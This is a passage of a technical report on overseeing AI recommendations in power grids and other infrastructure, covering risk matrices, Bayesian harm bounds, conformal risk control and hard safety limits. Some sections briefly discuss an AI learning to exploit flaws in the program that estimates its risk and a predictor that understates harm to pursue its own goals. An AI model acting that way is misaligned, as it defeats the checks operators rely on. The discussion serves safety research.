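The risk rating determines the type of human oversight. At the high level, a person keeps authority over the decision and the AI system only supports it. At medium and medium-high, a person has to approve each output before anyone acts on it. Below that, the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. In three examples from Kandikatla and Radeljić, a loan-approval system rates high, a system that predicts which students will struggle rates medium-high, and one that schedules patients' appointments needs only monitoring. They also suggest that predictive maintenance in a factory could run under monitoring,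 while a decision to shut down production needs a person's approval or full control.

Any tool whose errors could black out a city has a high consequence rating, so it would be rated at least medium risk and always need human approval. That is a sensible default for a switching tool. But the risk rating applies to the tool as a whole, so it is the same on a lightly loaded Sunday as on a cold weekday evening. It is also the same for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time as for one that is wrong 20% of the time, unless the assessor reflects the error rate in the consequence rating. Kandikatla and Radeljić do include the probability of harm in that rating, along with its severity and the chance of detecting an error in time, but a reader can't tell which of these factors led to a rating of "high".

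Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a scheme for AI agents in banks. It scores an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. A third score, capped at 20, reflects the tools the agent can use, with more weight for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The total is:

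R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

An agent with a total score of at least 28.5 belongs to Tier 1, which requires the strictest tests, including attempts to manipulate the agent with hostile prompts. An agent that scores below 15.2 belongs to Tier 3 and needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs. The cap on the tool score stops a harmless agent from reaching a higher tier just because it can read many databases. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate the scheme only on 17 simulated agents, so there is no evidence yet that the tiers match real losses.

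Suppose an advisory tool in a national grid's control room gets the maximum scores for impact and tools, but an operator approves every action. Its total under the formula is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier. A tool whose errors could do the most damage would then receive the lightest testing because the operator is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the operator misses 30% of them, as in the running example, light testing is hard to justify.

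Organisations also inherit matrices from elsewhere without checking whether they fit. White (2013), in *Safety Risk Matrices*, describes finding an unsuitable matrix at a railway and having to establish and justify another based on the needs of a modern railway and its local risks. White also asks whether matrices need recalibrating as automation grows. An AI tool might make a hundred recommendations in the time an operator used to make one decision, so a likelihood of harm per decision that was once acceptable could produce far more harm per year.

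### Ratings that reverse the order of risks

Cox's main results assume that users have placed every risk in the correct cell of the matrix. Even then, the matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A risk gets a high rating if both values are above 0.5, a low rating if both are below, and a medium rating otherwise. A risk with probability and severity both at 0.51 gets a high rating, although the product of the two values is only 0.26. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0 gets a medium rating, although its product is 0.49, almost twice as large.

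Moving the boundaries doesn't solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the proofs, gives a geometric reason. On a graph of probability against severity, points with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe harm has to be less likely to give the same product. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow these curves.

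The errors get worse when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. In Cox's example, the probability is always 0.75 minus the severity:

| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal and falls as they move apart. A low rating requires both values to be below 0.5, so it covers the middle of the range, where the product is above 0.125. The medium ratings cover the two ends, where the product is below 0.125. Every risk rated low is therefore larger than every risk rated medium. Using the ratings to decide which of a low and a medium risk is larger would always give the wrong answer, while guessing at random would be right half the time. Cox calls the matrix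 "worse than useless" in such cases.

Real risks rarely follow such a neat line, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect more severe events to be less frequent in many places where people use matrices, because risk managers put the most effort into making the most serious events rare. Power grids are an example, since the N-1 rule is meant to keep single failures from turning into large ones.

A matrix also leaves many comparisons undecided. Cox estimates that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The matrix can't rank two risks with the same rating, and risks rated medium can overlap in size with those rated low or high, so only pairs with one high and one low rating can be ranked reliably. If risks are spread evenly over a three-by-three matrix with one high cell and five low cells, only about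 12% of pairs are of this kind (2 × 1/9 × 5/9).

Another of Cox's examples, which Krisper (2021) retells in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the weekly leak gets a higher risk rating because each spill does more damage. But the smaller spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak.

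The same thing can happen with an AI tool that makes many minor recommendations. In the grid operator's matrix, an action with a 0.9% chance of causing a €1.1 million loss gets a low rating, so the software carries it out automatically. The expected loss from each such action is €9,900, so if the tool recommends a thousand a year, the expected annual loss is €9.9 million, and nobody has reviewed any of the actions. A limit on the total expected loss from automatic actions would catch this problem, which ratings of individual actions miss.

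### Why multiplying ranks is invalid

Some organisations number their likelihood and severity categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. The numbers are only ranks, so the score isn't an expected loss, even though it is calculated like one. Krisper explains that ranks show the order of the categories but not how far apart they are, just as finishing fourth in a race doesn't mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished second.

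The numbers assigned to the categories can therefore determine which risk ranks higher. Suppose action A has a likelihood rank of 2 and a severity rank of 5, while action B has ranks of 3 and 4. A scores 2 × 5 = 10 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12, so B looks worse. If the five severity categories are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, A scores 2 × 16 = 32 and B scores 3 × 8 = 24. A now looks worse, although neither action has changed.

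In an aviation risk matrix that Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, gives as an example, a nuisance that is likely to occur many times scores 10, while a possible event with serious injuries scores 9. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme has the same weakness. At autonomy level 2, an action goes ahead after a delay unless someone stops it, and at level 4, people see only exceptions. Multiplying by these numbers treats level 4 as exactly twice as risky as level 2, but the definitions don't support that ratio.

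Adding ranks can be valid if every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten. Adding the ranks is then equivalent to multiplying the probability by the severity, apart from rounding within each category. Few scales that use words such as "moderate" and "major" meet this condition.

### A test on blood transfusions

Cox's proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for a real case in which severe harms were rare and chose infections from contaminated blood. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for 12 infections. These ranged from HIV, which is severe and was found in about one in a million donors, to the Epstein-Barr virus, which they rated as mild and was found in 90% of donors. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

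The matrix did better than Cox's example would suggest. Of the 12 infections, each one with a higher rating also had a larger product of frequency and severity than those rated lower. But the categories were very broad, and the largest risk rated low was a thousand times the smallest with that rating.

Vatanpour and colleagues had to add four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones, to produce a reversal. Two of these got a medium rating with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real but mild infection, got a low rating with a risk of 3, or 10 according to the curve. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not let the ratings determine those decisions.

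The test has two weaknesses. None of the real infections got a high rating, so the test provides little evidence about the part of the matrix where mistakes matter most. The researchers also chose the severity numbers themselves, counting HIV, for example, as 10,000 times as severe as TT virus. The calculation they compared the matrix with was therefore partly subjective, and different severity numbers could have produced more or fewer reversals.

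### How people read matrices

A matrix can also fail because people misread it. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw invented flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the corner for the most severe and likely risks, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions, such as how likely a risk was, and 18 harder ones that involved comparing risks.

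Most people could find a risk on the matrix, with average scores of almost 7 out of 8 on the basic questions. Comparing risks was much harder. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct comparisons out of 18, and people with only the text averaged 7.2, a difference too small to rule out chance. People with the logarithmic matrix averaged slightly more, at 7.75, and it was the only format that clearly beat the text after the researchers adjusted for skill with numbers.

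The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels on the scales. Each category stood for values about five times as large as the one before. Some people saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly. This is probably the most useful practical result in the research on matrices, because changing the numbers on the axes is easy.

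Colours can also mislead people. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, even when this biased their decision. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. Control room staff could therefore spend money moving a risk from just inside red to just inside yellow when the same money would reduce a larger risk by more without changing its colour.

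The participants were mostly people with little experience of matrices, and they were judging unnamed flood risks, so grid operators might do better. Misreading the table also matters less if software assigns the rating. It still matters when an operator compares several recommendations from the same tool, as planners do when a switching program offers options ranging from cautious to drastic.

### The defenders' replies and better designs

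Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts Cox's points but thinks they apply to any tool. In his view, none can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, and all can give different risks the same rating. This is partly right, since an expected-loss calculation with very uncertain inputs can't reliably tell two similar risks apart either. But a calculation at least puts 0.49 above 0.26 when those are the inputs, while a matrix can lose that information even when its users have it.

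Talbot also argues that the risk manager, not the matrix, should choose how to treat a risk. That defence is reasonable when people use a matrix to start a discussion, but it fails for tiered approval, where the software acts on recommendations rated low-risk without a manager reviewing them.

Talbot (2023) makes the stronger objection that critics often base their analysis on badly designed matrices. Better design does remove some errors. Cox proposed that, at a minimum, every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The Eight to Late post derives several rules from this requirement. A high cell can't share an edge with a low cell, and no high cell can be in the row for the least likely harms or the column for the least severe. A matrix therefore needs at least three ratings. Two further requirements are that a small increase in probability and severity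 never turns low directly into high, and that equal risks get equal ratings as far as possible. Together, these requirements leave only one colouring for a three-by-three matrix, in which the bottom row and left column are low, the top right cell is high, and the other cells are medium.

The grid operator should check the numbers before copying that colouring, because it would give a low rating to any harm in the bottom row, the least likely category, including a cascade. The colouring makes sense when both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, since the largest product in the bottom row is then 0.33 and the smallest in the high cell is 0.44. In the operator's matrix, a chance of just under 1% of a €2 billion cascade is an expected loss of almost €20 million, while the high cell starts at €1 million (10% of €10 million). The software would carry out the action that risks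 the cascade automatically because it is rated low, even though its expected loss is larger than that of some actions rated high.

The operator's matrix meets Cox's minimum requirement because the boundaries on both scales rise by a factor of ten. Every low rating means an expected loss below €100,000, and every high rating means one above it. But a medium rating can cover a wide range of expected losses. A 0.001% chance of an €11 million loss gets a medium rating and takes up a reviewer's time, although its expected loss is only €110. A 0.9% chance of a €9 million loss gets a low rating and no review, although its expected loss is €81,000. The cascade, taken separately, also gets a medium rating, with an expected loss of €400,000 if nobody reviews the switching.

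Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, surveyed people with experience in occupational safety to find category names that assessors can tell apart. Better names should reduce accidental disagreement, but an operator also needs a written rule on whether to rate the likely harm or the worst one. Rating both and acting on the higher result would at least prevent assessors from overlooking a possible cascading failure because a local outage is more likely.

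With these corrections, a matrix is a reasonable way to decide who should review a recommendation. It can separate very small risks from very large ones, and an approval rule that people follow may be more useful than a calculation they don't have time to make. But it is poorly suited to choosing between the switching and the generator change, because it leaves out the €200,000 that refusing would cost. Operators who have usable estimates could keep the approval tiers and set them directly by expected loss, which would remove the reversals between cells. Without such estimates, they would still have to judge whether the chance of harm is under 1%, and the matrix provides no evidence for that.

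## Setting an upper limit on the probability of harm

Expected-loss calculations and risk matrices both start from a best estimate of the chance of harm, and that estimate can be too low. In the running example, an error of just over a third would reverse the decision. People who want a guarantee therefore ask for an upper bound on that chance. The operator sets a threshold in advance and refuses any action whose bound is above it.

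Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain how to set an upper limit on the probability of harm using the example of a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm gives a wrong estimate if the correct member is in the minority. Using the most pessimistic forecast is safe, but if the theories are not equally plausible, one far-fetched theory can block every action. The paper proposes using a pessimistic forecast from among the plausible theories.

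### The Bayesian proposal step by step

1. List many theories of the world. Each one has to predict both the observations and the probability that a proposed action causes harm.
2. Give each theory a starting weight, which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the actual observations, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
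4. For the proposed action, multiply each theory's weight by the harm probability it predicts.
5. Pick the theory with the largest product. The harm probability under that theory is the bound.
6. Refuse the action if the bound exceeds the threshold.

Suppose an operator has three theories about a proposed switching, with these invented numbers:

| Theory | Weight | Harm probability | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
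| The grid model is accurate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A breaker is not in its recorded position | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The relays will no longer detect a fault | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.0279, so the average harm probability is 2.8%. The breaker theory has the largest product, so the bound is 20%. An operator with a threshold of 5% would switch if they used the average, but not if they used the bound.

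The bound does not cover the worst case. If the relay theory is true, the probability of harm is 90%, and a bound of 20% is much too low. This happens because the relay theory has too little weight to set the bound.

Reassuring evidence can also raise the bound. Suppose the operator phones the substation and learns that the breaker is where it should be. This rules out the breaker theory, and the other two weights become 0.989 and 0.011. The average falls to 1.1%, but the relay theory now has the largest product, so the bound rises to 90%. With a threshold of 25%, switching that was approved before the call would now be refused, although the call found nothing wrong.

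### What the proofs guarantee

The rule above comes with a proof for independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. With such data, the true theory eventually gets more weight than any other. The rule chooses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, so the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since the chosen theory has no more weight than the true one, its harm probability must be at least as high. The bound therefore holds from some point onwards, but the proof doesn't show how many observations this takes. An operator can't tell from the weights whether that point has passed, because a false theory can also have the most weight before then.

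Grid data are not independent. Weather persists from one hour to the next, and each switching changes the later measurements. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove something weaker. With a probability of at least 95%, the weight of the true theory never falls below 5% of its starting weight. (The same holds for any other confidence level, so at 99% the figure is 1%.)

Dividing the largest product by 5% of the true theory's starting weight gives one upper bound. If the three grid theories started with equal weights of one third, this bound is 0.018 ÷ 0.0167, or 108%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%.

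A stronger bound is the highest harm probability among the theories that carry enough weight. A theory is kept if its weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. For 95% confidence, the fraction has to be below 5% of one third, or about 1.67%. At a fraction of 1.6%, the breaker theory stays and the relay theory drops out, so the bound is 20%. For 99% confidence, the fraction has to be below 0.33%. The relay theory then stays, and the bound is 90%. This guarantee covers all times and all proposed actions at once, which is useful in a control room where the operator has to make decisions repeatedly.

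### The exploding bandit experiment

The paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine. In each episode, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Some of the features earn a reward, but the agent doesn't know which ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The reward also includes random noise. If the reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. They compared the two bounds with the plain average and with a rule that is given the true theory.

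The chosen fraction strongly affected how the bound for dependent data performed. With a fraction near zero, the bound blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a fraction near one, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The experiment violates the assumptions of the bound for independent data, which was about as cautious as the other bound with a low fraction.

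These results do not strongly support replacing the average. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires a fraction below about 0.005%, in the range where the rule blocked nearly everything. With high fractions, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An artificial game can't settle how the bounds would perform on a grid, but it shows that the guarantee can require blocking nearly every action even when the true theory is on the list.

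Many agents also died under the cheating rule when the threshold was 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying. Like the ratings in a risk matrix, a threshold for single actions therefore has to reflect how many actions the operator will take.

### The true theory has to be on the list

All of these proofs require the true theory to be among those considered, with a starting weight above zero. The paper shows what can happen otherwise, using what amounts to a fair coin and only two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. The weights never settle, however many tosses there are, and nearly all the weight keeps shifting from one theory to the other.

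Every grid model simplifies the real grid, so an operator's list of theories will probably never include the exact truth. With independent data, the weight should then concentrate on the theories that best predict the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary measurements very well and still be wrong about a rare failure. All three grid theories above might use the same incorrect line rating, and then even the most pessimistic one could underestimate the probability of harm. Errors in a plant simulator would have the same effect whenever the theories share that simulator.

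The data also have to record harm correctly. One theory might define harm as an outage, and another as an outage that appears in the company's log. Both make the same predictions until the logging fails, so data from before the failure can't show which definition is correct.

Bengio and colleagues list further open problems. The bound could massively overestimate harm, and calculating the weights and finding the cautious theory may take too long at run time. The AI that proposes the actions might also learn to exploit errors in the program that estimates their risk.

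### Work on the proposal since 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The paper acknowledges that if the system considers a scenario practically impossible, its probability of harm in that scenario is undefined. It suggests rejecting questions about such scenarios, especially if harm could result. On a power grid, this would block the AI's advice during a storm so extreme that the system had practically ruled it out.

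LawZero, a Montreal organisation where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as building a tool that could be attached to existing models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the part of the system that makes the predictions. The main concern is a predictor that has developed its own goals during training and understates harm to achieve them. The paper argues that such predictors are rare and that training will not favour them if it never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

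This is a different risk from the one the 2024 bounds address. The argument does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. A grid operator would probably worry more about those two problems than about a scheming predictor. The work is also theoretical. For example, it specifies what the training-data preparation step must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it.

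The 2026 design improves on a fixed threshold in one way, by comparing the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining. Suppose the switching has a 2.8% chance of causing harm and the generator change has a 0.1% chance. The odds of harm are then about 29 times as high with the switching. If abstaining also carries a high risk, the same action looks much better. But if the fallback carries no risk, as the running example assumes, any action with even a slight risk has an infinite ratio and fails the test.

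### Conformal risk control

A different method needs only a set of past cases with known outcomes, not a list of theories. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses such calibration cases to choose how cautious a system should be. Suppose a simulator gives each recommendation a danger score, and the operator acts only on recommendations that score below a cut-off. The loss is 1 if the operator acts and harm follows, and 0 otherwise. A stricter cut-off cannot increase this loss, because it only removes actions.

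The method picks the least strict setting λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R(λ) is the average loss in those cases at setting λ, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit on the average loss. The term B/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the next case will bring the largest possible loss. This assumption has a large effect when there are few calibration cases.

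With losses capped at 1 and a limit of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 calibration cases even if none of them shows a loss, because R(λ) is then zero and the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01. If one case shows a loss of 1 at the chosen setting, the minimum rises to 199. An operator with too few cases gets the strictest setting, which here means refusing everything.

The same formula can limit the expected loss in euros. If the largest possible loss is €2 billion and the limit is €200,000 per decision, the operator would need 9,999 cases without any loss. At 100 decisions a year, collecting them would take about a century. Simulated cases would be much faster to collect, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator.

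### An average guarantee and a single case

The guarantee limits the average probability of harm to 1% over many possible sets of calibration cases and many possible next cases. The particular recommendation in front of the operator can have a higher chance of causing harm. For example, the limit still holds if actions are harmless on the 95% of days that are ordinary and cause harm 20% of the time on the unusual 5%.

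Results also vary from one calibration set to another. In a medical imaging test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a program misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average stayed below the limit, as intended, but a hospital using just one of those splits could easily have ended up above 10%.

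The cases also have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the states and actions in a control run don't meet this condition. The paper uses a version of conformal inference that adjusts as new data arrive, but this only limits the average error rate over time, so a long period with few errors could offset a run of errors in a single night.

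Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the guarantee can weaken when conditions change. They measure how far each calibration case's distribution is from the new case's by the largest difference in the probability of any event. They add up these differences, multiply the sum by the largest possible loss, and add the result to the limit. With 99 cases that each differ by 0.001, a 1% limit becomes 10.9%. The actual risk may be much lower, but the proof guarantees only that it is no higher than 10.9%.

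The original guarantee also does not hold if a stricter setting can increase the loss. This can happen on a grid, because refusing a switching action may leave a line overloaded until it fails. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases if the chosen setting is stable, meaning that changing a few data points hardly affects it.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead limits how far a new AI system may depart from an existing safe one. If experienced operators open a certain connection in 1% of similar situations, and calibration allows the AI to do so at most five times as often, the AI could open it in at most 5% of them. The paper tests the method on medical questions, a machine-learning task and the design of biological molecules, but not on infrastructure. The method would also rule out any action that operators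 never take, so a tool such as GridOptions could no longer propose unfamiliar solutions.

### A grid test with fresh samples

The best infrastructure evidence comes from a method that collects new calibration cases each time conditions change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this method to the N-1 check. A full power-flow calculation for every possible outage takes time, so operators often use a quick estimate and skip the outages that look harmless. That estimate can be wrong, especially when an AI system moves the grid into an unfamiliar state.

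Manoharan's method also starts with the quick estimate, but then runs the full calculation on a random sample of outages. It uses the sample to find a cut-off below which, with 90% confidence, no more than 15% of outages would overload a line. Every outage above the cut-off gets the full calculation, while those below it get no further check. If the quick estimate is poor, more outages need the full calculation, but the limit still holds. Even if the sample shows no overloads, it must include at least 15 outages below the cut-off, or 27 in the version that also optimises the sample size.

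The tests used three public grid models with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes. On two of them, cut-offs based on past data failed when the load changed, and 50% to 86% of the skipped outages would have overloaded a line. With fresh samples, the share was at most 1.2% on all three models, and the method saved 29% to 75% of the full calculations. In a separate test on the 300-node grid, a new controller that minimised costs took over. With the old cut-off, the share was then 16.6%, slightly above the 15% limit. The new method kept it at 4.3% but saved only 16% of the calculations.

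This is good evidence that a limit calibrated on old data can fail when a new controller takes over, and that fresh samples can fix this. But the limit applies to the share of skipped outages that would overload a line, not to the probability that a recommendation causes harm. A limit of 15% is also much weaker than the N-1 rule, which allows no such outages. Manoharan states the method doesn't replace a complete check where policy requires one.

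On the 300-node grid, a complete check takes about three seconds, so an operator considering a single switching action could run it. The time saved by the new method matters more when a program has to compare many options. Checking 1,000 candidates would take about 50 minutes with complete checks and about 13 minutes with the new method, which could allow planners with 45 minutes to find a solution in time.

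### Proving that an action is safe in a model

Formal verification means proving that an action keeps a system within its limits in every situation that a model allows. The proof therefore covers situations in the model that a simulation would miss because nobody thought to run them.

Suppose an AI system at a water works recommends running a pump for two hours to fill a tank. The tank currently contains 800 cubic metres of water, and the volume must stay below 950. The pump delivers between 90 and 110 cubic metres an hour, and customers use at least 40. A simulation with a typical flow of 100 and demand of 60 ends at 880, which looks safe. A proof of safety uses the worst combination, a flow of 110 and demand of 40, in which the tank gains 70 cubic metres an hour and reaches 940 after two hours. Every other combination gives a lower volume, so the tank can't overflow as long as the assumptions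 hold.

If demand falls to 30 because a large factory closes for the day, the level can reach 960. The calculation is still correct, but it assumes that demand is at least 40. A proof can therefore bound the probability of harm only when combined with an estimate of how often its assumptions fail. If there is a 0.5% chance that demand falls below 40 and the other assumptions are certain, the probability of an overflow is at most 0.5%.

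Power engineers use similar reasoning in robust optimisation, which looks for the cheapest plan that works for every situation in a chosen set. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reserves scheduled 15 minutes ahead. The plan must keep enough reserve power available, and deliverable where it is needed, for every combination of renewable output in the set. If the set has a suitable shape, these infinitely many conditions can be reduced to a finite number of equations and inequalities.

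Proofs are harder to obtain for a switching action that could start a cascade, because the model would have to cover protective relays and how the grid behaves after a fault. The usual substitute is simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) runs a fast simulation of each action an AI proposes and filters out the unsafe ones. The check is the same however well the AI was trained, but it doesn't prove that an action is safe in situations the simulation leaves out.

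### The price of refusing too much

The most common objection to harm bounds is that they block too many useful actions. The slot-machine experiment and the work on reserves both support this objection. A standard way to choose the set of situations is to make it large enough to contain the actual renewable output with a given probability. Stratigakos and colleagues found that schedules based on such sets exceeded their reliability targets by more than 11 percentage points and cost more to operate. When they chose the size of the set by how often the schedule itself would fail, reliability came within about three points of the target. Much of the excess caution therefore came from limiting how often output fell outside the set, rather than how often the schedule failed. But reliability within three points of the target can still fall below it, so an operator who needs a strict guarantee might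 prefer the larger set.

Refusing to act on a recommendation has little downside when a good fallback exists. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that power grids already have monitoring, alarms and protection logic, and treats fallback as part of their design. Caution can even improve results. In the molecule-design experiments of Prinster and colleagues, a moderate risk limit did so because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

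The strength of this reply depends on the price of the fallback. In the example of the three grid theories, the average harm probability is 2.8% and the bound is 20%. If each harm costs €24.95 million on average, as in the running example, the expected loss from switching is about €696,000. If changing generator output instead costs €200,000, the operator should refuse the switching under both the expected-loss rule and a 5% threshold on the bound, so the caution costs nothing extra. If generators are scarce and the change costs €2 million, the expected-loss rule favours switching, but the threshold still requires the operator to refuse. The guarantee then adds about €1.3 million to the expected cost of a single decision.

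A company can reduce this cost by letting the threshold rise with the price of the fallback. The break-even probability of harm is about 0.8% when the generator change costs €200,000 and 8% when it costs €2 million. An 8% threshold would still block an action with an upper bound of 20%, but it would allow many actions that a fixed 1% limit blocks.

An upper limit on the probability of harm is hardest to use when the fallback is dangerous too. An operator with no spare generation may only be able to switch or wait. Suppose waiting has an estimated 5% chance of causing an outage, and the upper limit for switching is 20%. Comparing the two figures unfairly favours waiting, because the 20% includes a margin for uncertainty and the 5% doesn't. The operator needs an upper limit for waiting as well. If that is 30%, a 5% threshold rules out both options, and the operator still has to choose one.

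## Limiting actions instead of scoring them

Expected losses, risk ratings and harm bounds all depend on someone judging how likely an AI recommendation is to cause harm. People can judge this fairly well for ordinary errors, which leave plenty of records, but rare disasters leave few or none. In the running example, the generator change would be cheaper if 10% of executed errors started a cascade instead of the assumed 1%, and hardly any grid company has seen enough cascades to rule out the higher figure.

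Some engineers would therefore restrict what the AI can do instead of scoring its recommendations. A hard limit works the same way whether the mistake came from a bad forecast, a hacked sensor or a flaw that nobody imagined. Suppose the control software allows switching only while neighbouring lines have at least a set amount of spare capacity, and this reduces the share of executed errors that start a cascade from 1% to 0.1%. The other errors still cause local outages. The expected loss falls by 72% whether the AI is wrong 2% or 20% of the time, so the operator can know that the limit helps without knowing how often the AI fails.

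### Independent trips and operating ranges

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for equipment that must work correctly to keep people and property safe. A typical example is a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, simple logic, and valve or breaker. It shuts equipment down ("trips" it) when a measurement crosses a limit, but it doesn't optimise anything.

Such a device would have helped in the water works example, where the tank could overflow if demand fell to 30 cubic metres an hour. A separate float switch that cuts the pump at 930 cubic metres needs no demand forecast and would act after about 98 minutes, before the tank reaches its limit of 950.

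The switch has to be separate from the AI system. If both rely on the same sensor, one fault can mislead both. Srivastava considers two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 2% of the time, but if the relationship between their failures is unknown, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

An operating range restricts the settings an AI system can request. For example, a controller might accept pump speeds between 40% and 90% and ignore anything else. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set safe operating bounds for their devices, partly because a model whose requests start reaching the bounds may have drifted. But a setting inside the range can still be wrong for current conditions. A pump speed of 80% that is fine when the tank is half empty is dangerous when it is nearly full, so a plant also needs the float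 switch.

### The N-1 rule as a hard limit

A grid operator can use the N-1 rule as a hard limit by running the check in software outside the AI system and refusing every switching action that fails it. The check preserves a safety margin but doesn't determine whether the recommendation is right. A bad recommendation that knocks out one line may use up that margin without causing a blackout, and operators then have to restore the margin before anything else fails.

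The check does not depend on the AI system's reasoning, but it gives weaker protection if both use the same grid model. If the model shows an open breaker as closed, the AI may recommend the wrong switching and the check may allow it.

### Staged execution, rollback and fallback

Rearranging a substation usually takes several breaker operations, so operators can carry out a recommendation in stages. After each stage, they compare the measured power flows with the model's predictions. If the model predicted 300 megawatts on a line and the meter shows 380, they stop, because something in the model is wrong. This gives them evidence about the specific recommendation, which an average error rate can't provide. However, an intermediate layout may be less secure than both the starting and final layouts, so it needs its own N-1 check.

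Rollback, or returning to the previous state, works well for a temperature setting or a software version but less reliably for a switching action. A breaker can close again within seconds, but closing it could damage equipment if the voltages on its two sides have drifted too far out of step.

A fallback takes over when the AI system stops or is no longer reliable. CISA and its partners advise operators to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's outputs have to be before that happens. A manual fallback requires people who can still do the work by hand, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills.

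### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more general reason to focus on limits. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators as well as its machines. Accidents occur when controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even when no component breaks. An event tree that multiplies the failure probabilities of components would miss such an accident.

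A European blackout on 4 November 2006 fits her description. The German grid operator E.ON Netz had switched off a line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Another line then came close to its limit, and staff connected two parts of a substation to relieve it. According to the investigation by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, the staff expected the current to fall, but it rose. The relay at the neighbouring company's end of the line had a lower limit than E.ON's staff had taken into account, and it disconnected the line. The European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. The relay and breakers worked, but control failed because staff misunderstood the state of the grid and, in their hurry, didn't calculate the effect of the switching first.

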